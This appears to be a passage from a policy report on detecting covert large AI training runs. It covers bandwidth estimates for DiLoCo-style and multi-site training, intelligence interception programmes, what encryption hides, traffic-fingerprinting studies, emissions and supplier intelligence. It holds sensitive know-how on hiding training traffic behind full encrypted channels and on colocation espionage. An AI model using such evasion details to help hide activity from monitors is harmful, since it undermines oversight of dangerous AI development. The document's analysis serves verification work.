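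An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, exchanged data less often. It trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 14 groups of eight H100s. Lidin and colleagues cite figures of about 38 minutes of training between exchanges and 8.3 minutes for each exchange. INTELLECT-1 compressed the data much less, to one byte per parameter, so its exchanges were larger even though the model was about a seventh of the size.

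### From bursts to a steady flow

Plain DiLoCo leaves a connection idle most of the time and then fills it, so the developer has to pay for a link that can handle the peak. Two later versions changed this traffic pattern.

Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, divides the model into pieces and exchanges them one at a time while training continues. The total data sent is about the same as before, but the peak transfer rate is lower.

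Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, also lets sites train without waiting for one another. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed and sends pieces of its model to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners are ready (one is enough in most of the experiments), then allows a short grace period for others to catch up. It combines their pieces, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends the result back. Douillard and colleagues developed the system mainly so that the other learners can carry on when one fails, since some chip in a very large cluster is nearly always broken.

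How evenly traffic flows depends on how the developer divides the model. Douillard and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that divided it by layer, so some steps had nothing to send and communication was bursty. Their scheme groups the model into 24 pieces of roughly similar size and exchanges one at every step. Traffic is still not perfectly even, because the piece that holds the model's representation of its vocabulary is much bigger than the others and is exchanged once every 24 steps.

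*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), the announcement on Google DeepMind's website, compares 0.84 Gb/s for the new method with 198 Gb/s for conventional training across eight data centres. Both figures come from a simulation and give the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model at one second per step. Part of the gap comes from compressing each value from 16 bits to 4. Without compression, the new method needs 3.3 Gb/s, which is 60 times less than conventional training rather than 236 times less.

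The team also ran a real test, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s. By the formula, a piece of this model at two bytes per parameter is 1 GB, which takes 1.6 to 4 seconds to send at those speeds. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data centre, because the exchanges fitted within the chips' computing time. Conventional training over the same connections was more than ten times slower. Douillard and colleagues concede that this comparison is somewhat contrived, since anyone planning to train conventionally across regions would arrange more bandwidth in advance.

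How far a developer can compress the changes matters a great deal to an interceptor, but the limit is not settled. In the DeepMind experiments, using 4 bits per value made almost no difference to the model, but using 2 bits raised its error on held-out text by 32%. Covenant-72B trained successfully with 2 bits per value, even though it sent only one value in 64. A likely reason is that it kept the omitted changes for the next round, but the two systems differ in many ways, so the result can't be attributed to that feature alone.

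An observer near one of these learners would see fairly constant traffic between the learner and the syncer for as long as the run lasted. The traffic would be about equal in both directions, since each piece the learner sends out comes back revised. In Covenant-72B, however, downloads were up to 19 times as large as uploads, and that ratio would change with the number of participants.

A larger transfer would occur occasionally, when a learner joins the run or returns after a long failure. Another learner then sends it all the parameters and running averages, which amount to three numbers per parameter. For the 12-billion-parameter model, that is 72 GB at two bytes per number. Douillard and colleagues expect learners to come and go because the system can use idle chips. In one simulated test, they varied the number of learners between 4 and 16 to imitate a day-night cycle. The set of sites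 that exchange traffic could therefore change during a run.

### Large data centres joined by their own fibre

Big companies have less need to limit the traffic between their sites. They can lay or lease optical fibre and exchange updates at every training step, much as they would inside one building.

AI companies already spread some training runs across several clusters or sites. *multicluster training*, a collection of notes, lists several cases. Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple sites, with a complete copy of the model in each group of 4,096 chips, and OpenAI confirmed that it had used several clusters for GPT-4.5. At a Microsoft conference in 2025, an executive described a network between the company's AI data centres with a bandwidth of up to 400 Tb/s, and said that customers could use it to train across regions. Nvidia has been adding support for communication between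 data centres to its standard software.

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research company, describes three Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska that are about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away, and reports that Google was upgrading its sites in the region with high-bandwidth fibre. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, has said Microsoft signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

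Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, describes a much bigger version, a run that would draw 10 gigawatts (GW) across 23 data centres next to existing gas power plants with spare capacity. A 4,800 km fibre network would connect them. Epoch AI concludes that this is technically feasible, contrary to the conventional view that a very large run needs one continuous site. The data centres would still be large, averaging about 430 MW each.

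If Llama 3.1-405B were trained at two sites that exchanged gradients at every step, each site would send about 650 Gb/s, again assuming ten seconds per step. This is less than a five-hundredth of the 400 Tb/s that Microsoft claims for its whole network. Over 69 days, the traffic would add up to roughly 480 PB in each direction, compared with 62 TB of training text.

Training split across several buildings produces the heaviest and most persistent traffic of all the patterns. An observer with access to the fibre would see very high traffic between the same few buildings, about equal in both directions, for weeks or months. It would drop when the run paused and stop when the run ended. Heavy traffic alone would not prove that a training run was under way, because companies also copy stored data between their sites, and a company that rents out computing power may carry its customers' traffic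 on the same cables. The traffic would also stay on private fibre, so someone watching the public internet might see nothing. The cables may be easier to find than the traffic, since somebody has to sell and bury them.

### Inferring the size of a run from its traffic

The table applies the formula to these cases. The last two rows are hypothetical, and the final one also assumes that Decoupled DiLoCo would work with 24 pieces on a model more than 30 times larger than the one in the cross-country test.

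| Run | Parameters | Sent by each site per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 10 GB | 46 minutes | 29 Mb/s |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 2 GB | 21 minutes | 12.5 Mb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, cross-country test | 12 billion | 1 GB | One training step | No more than the link's 2–5 Gb/s |
| Llama 3.1-405B at two sites, conventional method | 405 billion | 810 GB | 10 seconds (assumed) | 650 Gb/s |
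| Llama 3.1-405B, Decoupled DiLoCo without extra compression | 405 billion | 34 GB | 10 seconds (assumed) | 27 Gb/s |

The figures cover one copy of each update. Some averaging methods send data around the sites more than once, which can nearly double the volume, so INTELLECT-1 may have sent more than the table shows.

Judging by this ranking, a run's size is hard to infer from its traffic. Covenant-72B has the lowest upload of the five, although its model was larger than two of the others and took more computation to train than INTELLECT-1. Rahman notes that methods of this kind could in theory train large models with less than 100 Mb/s.

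In the formula, a site's traffic depends on the number of parameters, the bytes for each, the compression and the time between exchanges, but not on the number of chips at the site or the amount of text they process. A site with eight chips and a site with 100,000 would send updates of the same size if they were training the same model with the same settings. The larger site would finish its steps faster or use more text in each one, and an observer of the link could not easily tell which.

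An observer who does not know how much an upload was compressed cannot be sure even of the model's number of parameters. A 2 GB upload could come from a model with 72.7 billion parameters compressed 146 times, or from one with a billion parameters at two bytes each and no compression. A mixture-of-experts model adds to the uncertainty because it uses only some of its parameters to process each token. It therefore needs little computation for its size, but its updates may still cover all of its parameters.

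Legal thresholds use total FLOP, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. An observer who somehow learned that the 2 GB uploads came from a model with 72.7 billion parameters would still not know the amount of text. Training that model on 1.1 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and training it on 15 trillion takes 6.5 × 10²⁴, which is above the draft treaty's prohibition. Each upload would be 2 GB in both cases.

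## What an interceptor can reach and what encryption leaves visible

These estimates assume that the observer can already see the link, which is a generous assumption for the largest runs. The publicly known interception programmes mostly collected cross-border traffic, while the heaviest training traffic stays inside one country, often on a company's own fibre. Even when an agency can reach a link, encryption hides the content and can hide nearly everything else.

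### Collection points

Undersea cables carry almost all data between continents, and many networks share each one. A cable comes ashore at a landing station, where someone with the operator's help can split off part of the light and copy the data. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, used this kind of access for a programme called Tempora. The Guardian reported in June 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that GCHQ had attached probes to more than 200 fibre links and could process 46 at a time. It kept content for three days and metadata for 30.

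Each link carried 10 Gb/s, so 46 of them carried 460 Gb/s. One site in a two-site training run of Llama 3.1-405B would send more than that with the conventional method. GCHQ also cut the volume by about 30% by discarding bulky traffic it considered of little value, such as peer-to-peer file sharing. It might well have discarded encrypted model updates too. GCHQ can presumably process far more today, but the internet also carries far more, and any bulk interception system has to discard most of it.

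The NSA's Upstream programme takes data from the internet's main links inside the United States, with the compelled help of the companies that run them. As the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog, described it in 2014, analysts supply "selectors", such as a foreign target's email address, and equipment on the link picks out the communications that contain them. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a selector, so Upstream now covers only communications to or from a target. A system like this can follow a developer whose addresses the NSA already knows, but it would probably miss encrypted files sent between two unknown sites.

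Later disclosures revealed interception at more places. Germany's foreign intelligence service copies traffic at the internet exchange point in Frankfurt, one of the world's largest sites where networks hand traffic to one another. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that Danish military intelligence had given the NSA access to cables passing through Denmark. Much of the public record thus concerns agencies tapping cables on their own territory or an ally's.

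The closest precedent for intercepting AI training is a joint NSA and GCHQ programme called MUSCULAR, which The Washington Post revealed in October 2013. The agencies had copied data from the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. They could do this because those links ran outside the United States and the companies had not encrypted all of the traffic on them. Google then sped up its encryption of these links, so a repeat would yield much less.

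Satellite links are easier to intercept because the signal covers a whole region. In October 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Maryland reported that they had recorded traffic from 39 satellites with about $800 of equipment, and that many operators had left sensitive links unencrypted. Microwave links send a narrow beam between towers, but part of the beam continues past the receiving dish, and American satellites picked up Soviet microwave traffic this way in the 1970s. A remote data centre might use either kind of link if no fibre ran nearby. A satellite link could carry the 12.5 Mb/s that a Covenant-72B participant uploaded on average, but not the 650 Gb/s that the conventional method uses.

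Traffic between two inland data centres in the United States or China would not normally cross an undersea cable or satellite link. If the owner has its own fibre, the traffic need not pass through an exchange point either. China's international traffic leaves through a small number of gateways, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, but an agency monitoring all of them would still miss updates sent between Inner Mongolia and Guizhou. Domestic traffic in smaller countries is more exposed. Some traffic between Canadian cities, for example, passes through the United States because of how the networks connect.

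A foreign agency that wants domestic traffic has to tap a cable inside the rival's territory, recruit someone who works for the network operator, or break into the operator's equipment. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. Such a break-in could give the intruder metadata about domestic traffic, although traffic on a company's private fibre might not pass through any equipment the intruder controls.

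Interceptors could also reach hardware through colocation, in which several companies rent space in one data centre and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, say that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. American and Chinese companies are looking for space in the same Southeast Asian markets, and landlords rarely reveal who the other tenants are. A tenant or a technician could plant a device near a neighbour's servers or swap a component for an altered one.

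Shah and Feldman are worried about AI model theft and cite no case in which a tenant has spied on a neighbour this way. An intelligence agency could still use the same access to learn whether the neighbour was training something. This is less likely to work against a very large run, because developers often keep big AI workloads apart from other work, according to *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (2025).

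### What encryption hides

Most traffic on the internet uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. When two computers connect, they agree on a secret key and then use it to encrypt everything they send. Version 1.3, from 2018, also encrypts the certificate that proves a server's identity, which earlier versions sent unencrypted.

TLS does not disguise how much data the computers exchange. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, put the relationship as

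size of encrypted data = size of original data + C,

where C is a small constant. TLS 1.3 allows the sender to add padding, but software often doesn't. If a site uploads a 2 GB model update over TLS, an observer can't read the update but can see that about 2 GB left the site, when it left, how long it took and which address it went to.

The destination address may not reveal much. Covenant-72B's participants sent their updates to Cloudflare, which stores files for many customers, so the address alone would not have identified the project. An observer can often also see the name of the website or service, because the first message usually contains it unencrypted. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, can hide that name.

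Other kinds of encryption hide more, as the table shows. They encrypt the connection between two sites rather than between two programs, and an operator can combine them.

| Protection | What it hides | What an observer of the link still sees |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | Content and the server's certificate | Addresses of both computers, often the service's name, sizes, timing, duration |
| Encrypted tunnel between sites, such as a VPN | Which computers at each site are communicating, and with what programs | Addresses of the two ends of the tunnel, total volume, timing, duration |
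| MACsec, which encrypts each frame (packet) on an Ethernet link | Internet addresses as well as content | Hardware addresses of the equipment at each end, frame sizes, timing |
| Encrypted optical channel that is always full | Also sizes, timing and total volume | That the cable exists, where it runs and how much it could carry |

The last row describes ordinary telecommunications equipment. Many long-distance optical systems send frames of a fixed size at a fixed rate, whether or not they have data to carry, and fill the empty ones with padding. If the operator encrypts the padding together with the data, an observer sees a constant stream of apparently random bits. An 800 Gb/s channel would look the same whether two sites were exchanging 650 Gb/s of gradients or were idle, so the observer could not tell when a training run started, paused or finished.

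Keeping a link full costs little on private fibre, because the owner has already paid for the capacity, but more on the public internet, where a customer may pay by volume. McDonald and Bar Or note that sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate gives strong protection but uses extra bandwidth and adds delay. A chatbot's users would notice the delay, but newer distributed training methods can tolerate some because they exchange updates while the chips keep computing. Rahman estimates that sites training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could vary their traffic into almost any irregular pattern without slowing the training.

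Link encryption hides addresses and volumes from someone observing the cable, but not from the operator of a router or storage service, who has to know where to deliver the data. Network companies commonly keep summaries of this traffic, called flow records, which list the source and destination addresses, the times and the number of bytes. An agency that can obtain these records doesn't need to tap anything, but if a company carries traffic only between its own buildings on its own equipment, only that company would have them.

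### Recognising an activity from encrypted traffic

Researchers have shown for more than twenty years that the size and timing of encrypted traffic can reveal what people do online. In website fingerprinting, the best-known example, a researcher visits each website on a list many times, records the encrypted traffic, and trains a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) to recognise each site's pattern. The method works even against Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit by relaying their traffic through several computers. Payap Sirinam and colleagues reported in 2018 that their classifier could tell 95 websites apart over Tor with 98% accuracy.

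Results are worse outside the laboratory. In 2022 Giovanni Cherubin and colleagues tested the method on real Tor users' traffic. Accuracy was above 95% when they monitored five popular websites, but below 80% when they monitored 25. Real users visit far more sites than any list contains, and the sites change.

McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, applied similar methods to conversations with language models. A chatbot usually sends its answer a word or a few words at a time, so the sizes of the encrypted packets follow the lengths of the words. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also sent about 11,700 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on versions of the question left out of training.

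For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it found with the share of its alarms that were correct. Sizes were much more informative than timing. For Mistral Large, a classifier using only sizes scored 100%, while the same type of classifier using only timing scored 64%.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected how many conversations about money laundering an observer could find if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they estimated that the observer could find 5–20% of them with no false alarms. This projection is fragile because a single error in the test data can change it greatly. For several models, the estimated share of alarms that are correct drops from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the conversations. One false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test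 questions would cause a drop of that size. The same error when the observer was trying to find only 20% would have cut the share to below 5%. They advise reading the projection conservatively, though they also found that classifiers improved with more data.

Defences helped only partly. Adding random padding to one model's answers lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Grouping words together or sending fake packets had a similar effect on another model. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after the researchers warned them.

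In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) later tested whether encrypted traffic reveals which model is in use. They recorded 60,000 conversations by sending 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models. Their classifier used the sizes, directions and timing of the traffic to identify the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, and the type of prompt, out of six, with 76.7% accuracy. In separate tests with teams of AI agents, it identified which of ten kinds of task a team was working on up to 90.7% of the time.

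The conditions favoured the classifier. The correct answer was always a category it had been trained on, and Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that the observer could tell where each conversation began and ended. The ten models were small and ran on the researchers' own server, so their traffic was not mixed with thousands of other people's on a busy network.

All of these experiments concern people using websites or finished models. They show that encryption leaves patterns that a classifier can learn, given plenty of labelled examples. They provide no direct evidence about training, which doesn't involve sending words one by one to a waiting user.

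### Experiments on training traffic

The closest experiments on training involve federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. As in DiLoCo, each device computes for a while between exchanges, sending almost no data. The time between exchanges depends partly on how much computation the model needs, so an eavesdropper can use it, along with the size of the upload, as a clue to the model.

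A group at George Mason University has published three studies of whether an eavesdropper can use this pattern to identify the type of model. The first, *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025), simulated the devices on a single PC. It tested whether classifiers could distinguish convolutional networks, which are common for images, from recurrent networks, an older design for sequences. In a very small test of 23 recordings, the best classifier sorted all of them correctly and two others made one mistake each.

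The second study, *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), used real devices on Wi-Fi. A laptop, a MacBook and a small Nvidia computer trained models together while the researchers recorded the encrypted traffic in pieces of about five minutes. For the same two types of model, the classifier scored 98–99% when it had been trained on every design in the test and 88–91% when the test included new designs.

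In the third, *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026), three devices trained neural networks over a 5G mobile network. A mobile base station continually announces which device may transmit, when and how much. These announcements are not encrypted, so anyone nearby with a suitable radio receiver can decode them. *FLINT*'s classifier used only the announcements to distinguish convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers (the type behind large language models), with an average score of 93%.

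FLINT then added traffic from outside the three categories, including background traffic with no training in it and traffic from models the classifier had not seen. The classifier was supposed to reject whatever it did not recognise, but it accepted 88.9% of this traffic as one of its known types of model. This is the most relevant result of the three studies for someone searching for covert training, because nearly all the traffic they see is something other than covert training. The test used a simple rule that rejected traffic when the classifier was unsure, and a classifier trained on ordinary traffic from the start would probably do better.

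These models were also tiny. In a test of defences, each FLINT update fit into 10 MB, while a full set of gradients for Llama 3.1-405B is 81,000 times as large. A five-minute recording covered several rounds of training in the FLINT experiments. Covenant-72B exchanged updates only once every 21 minutes, so most five-minute recordings would have missed the exchange.

A search of the published literature in late 2026 found no study that tests whether a data centre's network traffic can show that it is training a large model. Agencies or cloud companies may have tested this privately. Without published tests, both the hope that internet providers could spot distributed training and Rahman's doubt about this are inferences from how training works.

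*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from sensors in the chips themselves to distinguish training from other work. Its data covers 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 examples of serving and 19 of ordinary computing. A traffic study would need roughly this kind of dataset, but the sensor readings require access to the machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that network switches could also supply measurements, but says that researchers still have to identify robust indicators.

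Inside a data centre, training traffic has a distinctive pattern. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* describes chips that start sending at about the same time, each with the same amount of data, in packets of uniform size. This pattern may not distinguish training from serving, because developers also split a model across chips to serve it, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out. If two sites exchanged gradients at every step, the pattern would also appear on the fibre between them, but an encrypted channel that was always full would hide it.

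Tests on simulated power readings suggest that a detector relying on traffic could also raise false alarms and miss real training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the detector mistook five other workloads, which alternated between computing and communicating as training does, for training in at least 97% of cases. Under two of the paper's three decision rules, it also missed around half of the cases of asynchronous training, in which machines don't wait for one another. With traffic, a program could cause false alarms by sending random files in regular bursts, and a detector could miss training that uses Decoupled DiLoCo, which already lets sites train without waiting for one another.

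A convincing traffic study would record the uplinks of many data centres, some training models and others serving them, copying backups or distributing video. It would then test its classifier on sites left out of the training data, including some whose operators were trying to fool it. Only large network and cloud companies hold enough of this data, and some of their customers would object to its release.

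### Signals that anyone can measure

Networks have to make some information public for the internet to work. Each large network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and projects such as the University of Oregon's Route Views collect and publish these announcements. An analyst might see a new network appear or an existing one gain a connection to a carrier. A new AI site could cause either, but so could a web-hosting firm, a university or a company that has leased spare addresses. A developer that already runs a large network can give a new site addresses from its existing blocks, in which case the announcements may not change.

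Five regional registries record who holds each block of IP addresses, often with a company name and postal address. These records can help identify who is behind a site already under suspicion, but they are less useful for finding new sites because the postal address may belong to a head office or a shell company, and records can be years out of date. Public logs of security certificates sometimes reveal a company's server names. A name like "gpu-cluster-04" would interest an analyst, but the cluster could be used for work other than AI training, such as rendering films.

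Scanners send a short message to every IPv4 address, the older and still common type, and record what replies. In 2013, researchers at the University of Michigan showed that one computer with a fast connection could do this in under 45 minutes. A scan can find login pages, remote-control panels for servers, and software that spreads AI work across many machines. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had broken into servers that ran one such program, Ray, and had been left open to the internet by their owners. Scans therefore catch careless operators, but someone hiding a large training run would put the machines behind a firewall. The newer IPv6 addresses are also far too numerous to scan one by one.

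Timing a reply, the method proposed for locating chips, also works on ordinary servers. Light travels through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds puts the server within 500 km of the sender. If the server replies, this can show that it isn't where its owner claims. When a relay in front of the server replies instead, the timing gives only the relay's location.

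Website owners can see which crawlers download their pages, and companies that protect many websites can see crawlers across all of them. A sudden rise in crawling by one company suggests that it wants more data, perhaps for a new model. But the company may instead be fetching pages for a search engine or an AI assistant, and a developer can avoid crawling by using Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages.

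Anybody can check these sources, so a government could present them as evidence without exposing a secret programme. They are most useful for supporting a suspicion about a particular company or site. None of them measures computation, and a data centre that communicates only through private links may not appear in any of them.

### Electromagnetic emissions

Electronic equipment gives off weak radio waves and magnetic fields that can reveal what it is doing. In 1985, Wim van Eck reconstructed the picture on a computer screen from outside the building. Screens are unusually easy targets because they repeat almost the same picture many times a second, which lets an eavesdropper average out the noise.

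AI chips give off signals too. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) measured the magnetic field around a graphics chip's power cable and used it to work out the structure of the neural network running on the chip. The sensor cost about $3, but it had to be next to the cable. Zihao Zhan and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could pick up radio emissions from graphics chips several metres away, even through a wall. The chips change their speed and voltage with their workload, and the resulting emissions were enough to infer which website the computer was displaying. Neither experiment measured a data centre's emissions from outside its fence.

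These signals are hard to pick up from farther away. At low frequencies, the magnetic field of a small source weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so it is about a trillion times weaker at 100 metres than at one centimetre. Radio waves fade more slowly, but metal racks and walls block part of them. Tens of thousands of chips also give off signals at once. If the chips train in step, their signals might add up to a detectable rhythm, but cooling and power equipment would add noise, and we found no published measurement that shows whether the rhythm could be detected despite it. Optical fibre, which carries most long-distance traffic, gives off no useful radio signal.

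Governments have shielded sensitive equipment against this kind of eavesdropping since the Cold War, under a programme called TEMPEST, and a state hiding an important AI project could do the same. An unshielded rack in a shared data centre is a more realistic target. A neighbouring tenant could put a sensor within a metre of it and leave it there for months.

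## Intercepting the people, suppliers and computers behind a project

A state that encrypts the link between two data centres and shields the racks inside them still has to hire engineers, construct a building and buy chips, and some of the people involved will be careless. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls insiders the leakiest part of any security project. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reviews 28 ways to check whether countries are complying with limits on AI research, and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably do the most to expose covert projects.

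Scher separates two tasks for an intelligence agency: watching people and organisations it already considers risky, such as the former staff of a leading AI company, and finding out who else it should watch. Interception suits the first task better, because an interceptor usually needs a name, phone number or email address to search for. Scher also expects AI research to be harder to spot than past weapons programmes, because its only inputs with much physical presence are chips and data centres, and research needs relatively few chips.

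### What each group gives away

| Group | What it has to communicate about | What the content could show | What metadata alone could suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Job offers, house moves, technical problems | What they are training and how far they have got | Specialists who used to work apart now call the same few people, or their phones spend every working day in one remote place |
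| Builders | Permits, drawings, deliveries | Floor plans, electrical capacity, opening date | A data-centre architect is in daily contact with a defence ministry |
| Chip brokers | Quotes, quantities, customs papers | The type and number of chips, perhaps the real buyer | A new trading company contacts several server makers and a freight firm within a month |
| Power and cooling suppliers | Orders, installation, repairs | The load the site can support | A chiller repair firm often calls a site with no known business |
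| Banks | Payments, loans, salaries | What a payment was for | Who paid whom, when and how much |

An order for cooling equipment can be more useful than weeks of uplink traffic. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity limits how many chips a site can run. At the earlier figure of 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, 13 MW of cooling would be enough for about 10,000, which could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a month. The same equipment could cool a data centre that streams films, so an analyst would still need evidence about the chips.

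Suppliers' messages are also easier to read than researchers'. Many people now use messaging apps that encrypt messages from one phone to the other, so an interceptor gets metadata at best. Ordinary business email, however, usually leaves readable copies with both the sender's and the recipient's mail providers. An agency that can compel or break into either provider can read a project's orders, even if the project's own security is excellent.

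After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to trace terrorists' money. Scher suggests that states could also use financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and hiring. This approach would work best on international payments, since a transfer between two banks in the same country may not appear in a foreign company's records.

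A large build-out involves many firms. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, counts 856 organisations with a stake in China's AI data centres, though a single secret site would need far fewer. Some of the evidence is public. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in government documents about data-centre projects in Xinjiang. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes a pilot project with C4ADS in which public data proved effective at identifying high-risk nuclear trade. Chip brokers might leave similar traces, although they can hide among a much larger number of legitimate buyers.

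Analysts need to be more cautious with metadata. If twelve engineers from four universities start phoning the same number in a provincial town, they may have joined a secret project, but they may also have joined a start-up or be planning a social event. An analyst would have a stronger case if the number belonged to a company that had also ordered 13 MW of cooling.

### How many people would have to keep quiet

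The smaller the project, the less there is to intercept, so the argument depends heavily on the size of the workforce. Published estimates measure different things: Baker and colleagues counted the people credited on released models, while MIRI's researchers estimate how many people a secret project could recruit from. Counting only "core contributors" reduces Baker and colleagues' totals considerably, to 85 for GPT-4, 222 for Llama 3 and 712 for Gemini. At MIRI, Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable figure for the researchers relevant to frontier AI, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts the number critical to it in the hundreds.

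Harack and colleagues doubt that interviews and whistleblowers would work when the stakes are high, because a state could employ only people it trusts, or keep verifiers away from anyone who had seen a violation.

None of these is an estimate of the smallest team that could train a large model in secret. GPT-4's credits include people who evaluated and deployed it, and a secret project could do without some of them. The credits also leave out the Microsoft staff who designed and managed the computing infrastructure, and a secret project would need people to do that work.

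A rough calculation shows how much the number matters. Suppose that each person has a chance p of giving the project away in any one year, and that these chances are independent. With n people, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of making a slip, the chance that at least one does is 92% for 500 people, 35% for 85 and 10% for 20. If stricter vetting cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the figure for 500 people falls to 39%, so the vetting protects the project about as much as cutting its staff from 500 to 85. The 0.5% and 0.1% values are invented, and real colleagues are not independent, since they follow the same rules and may make the same mistakes. The agency would also have to intercept the slip and understand what it meant.

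The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a mixed precedent because its huge workforce made leaks likely, but they reached only one of the rivals. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers, and the FBI checked their backgrounds. Soviet intelligence still had sources inside, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Germany learned so little that some of its captured physicists at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

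### Smaller teams with more automation

AI systems now do some of the work that used to require staff. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI models were increasingly capable of software engineering and AI research. In 2026, according to Scher, leading AI companies were trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, although people still played an important part.

A company that automates part of its research may keep all its staff and do more research, but a state that wanted secrecy could use the same tools to keep its team small. The counts from GPT-4, Llama 3 and the first Gemini models may therefore overstate the research staff that a secret project would need now.

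Scher expects AI systems to take over much more of AI research within the next several years. For now, most of this research needs both human experts and computing power, but once AI systems are good enough at it, computing power alone will be enough. Software is easy to copy and harder to detect than a person. It also has no former colleagues to call for advice, and messages between AI agents can stay on the internal network. However, the project would need to run a capable model on its own chips, because a foreign company that rented it a model could see its research questions.

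Small groups can already do some of the preparatory work. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed around half the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large effort, but they accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of machine intelligence.

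Automation reduces the number of people who build and supply a data centre much less than it reduces the number of researchers. If AI systems replace most of the researchers, interceptors will have to rely more on suppliers, whose communications reveal the size of a site more readily than its purpose.

### Reading data on the computers themselves

Access to the computers at either end of a connection avoids the encryption that limits interception on a cable, because those computers must be able to read the data.

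Access to a project's computers could also reveal things that intercepted traffic does not. Developers keep logs of their training runs. If a log showed that a model with 405 billion parameters had processed 5 trillion tokens so far, the usual formula would give 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, already above the European threshold. Emails or payroll records on an office computer could show who was responsible.

The computers that would reveal the most about a covert project would be among the hardest to reach. AI Frontiers says a secret American AI project would need its own servers, with no connection to the outside world. A supplier's office computer might be easier to get into, but it would probably hold drawings and invoices and nothing about the model.

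A break-in also carries risks that passive listening mostly avoids. If the other state discovers it, the agency loses its access and perhaps the tools it used, which may have taken years to develop. The other state also learns what the agency was looking for and can check its other systems for the same intruder.

It may also mistake spying for preparation for sabotage, because an intruder who can read files can often delete or alter them. American officials described the Salt Typhoon break-ins at telecommunications companies as espionage. In February 2024 they said that another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis. They based this partly on its choice of targets, which made little sense for espionage. The owner of a data centre training a valuable model could not infer an intruder's purpose in this way, because the site would be worth both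 spying on and sabotaging.

Open proposals for sabotage have made governments more likely to mistake spying for an attack. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by being ready to disable rival projects, possibly with cyberattacks. A government that took this argument seriously might treat any intrusion into its training cluster as the start of an attack, even if the intruder only wanted to measure how much computation the project was using.

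An agency that can reach a training log may also be able to steal the model's weights, and the owner cannot easily rule out that it has done so. If the agency's aim is to enforce a limit on dangerous models, stealing one would leave two states with it instead of one. The agency could decide not to take the weights, but its own government might want them.

### When researchers stop publishing

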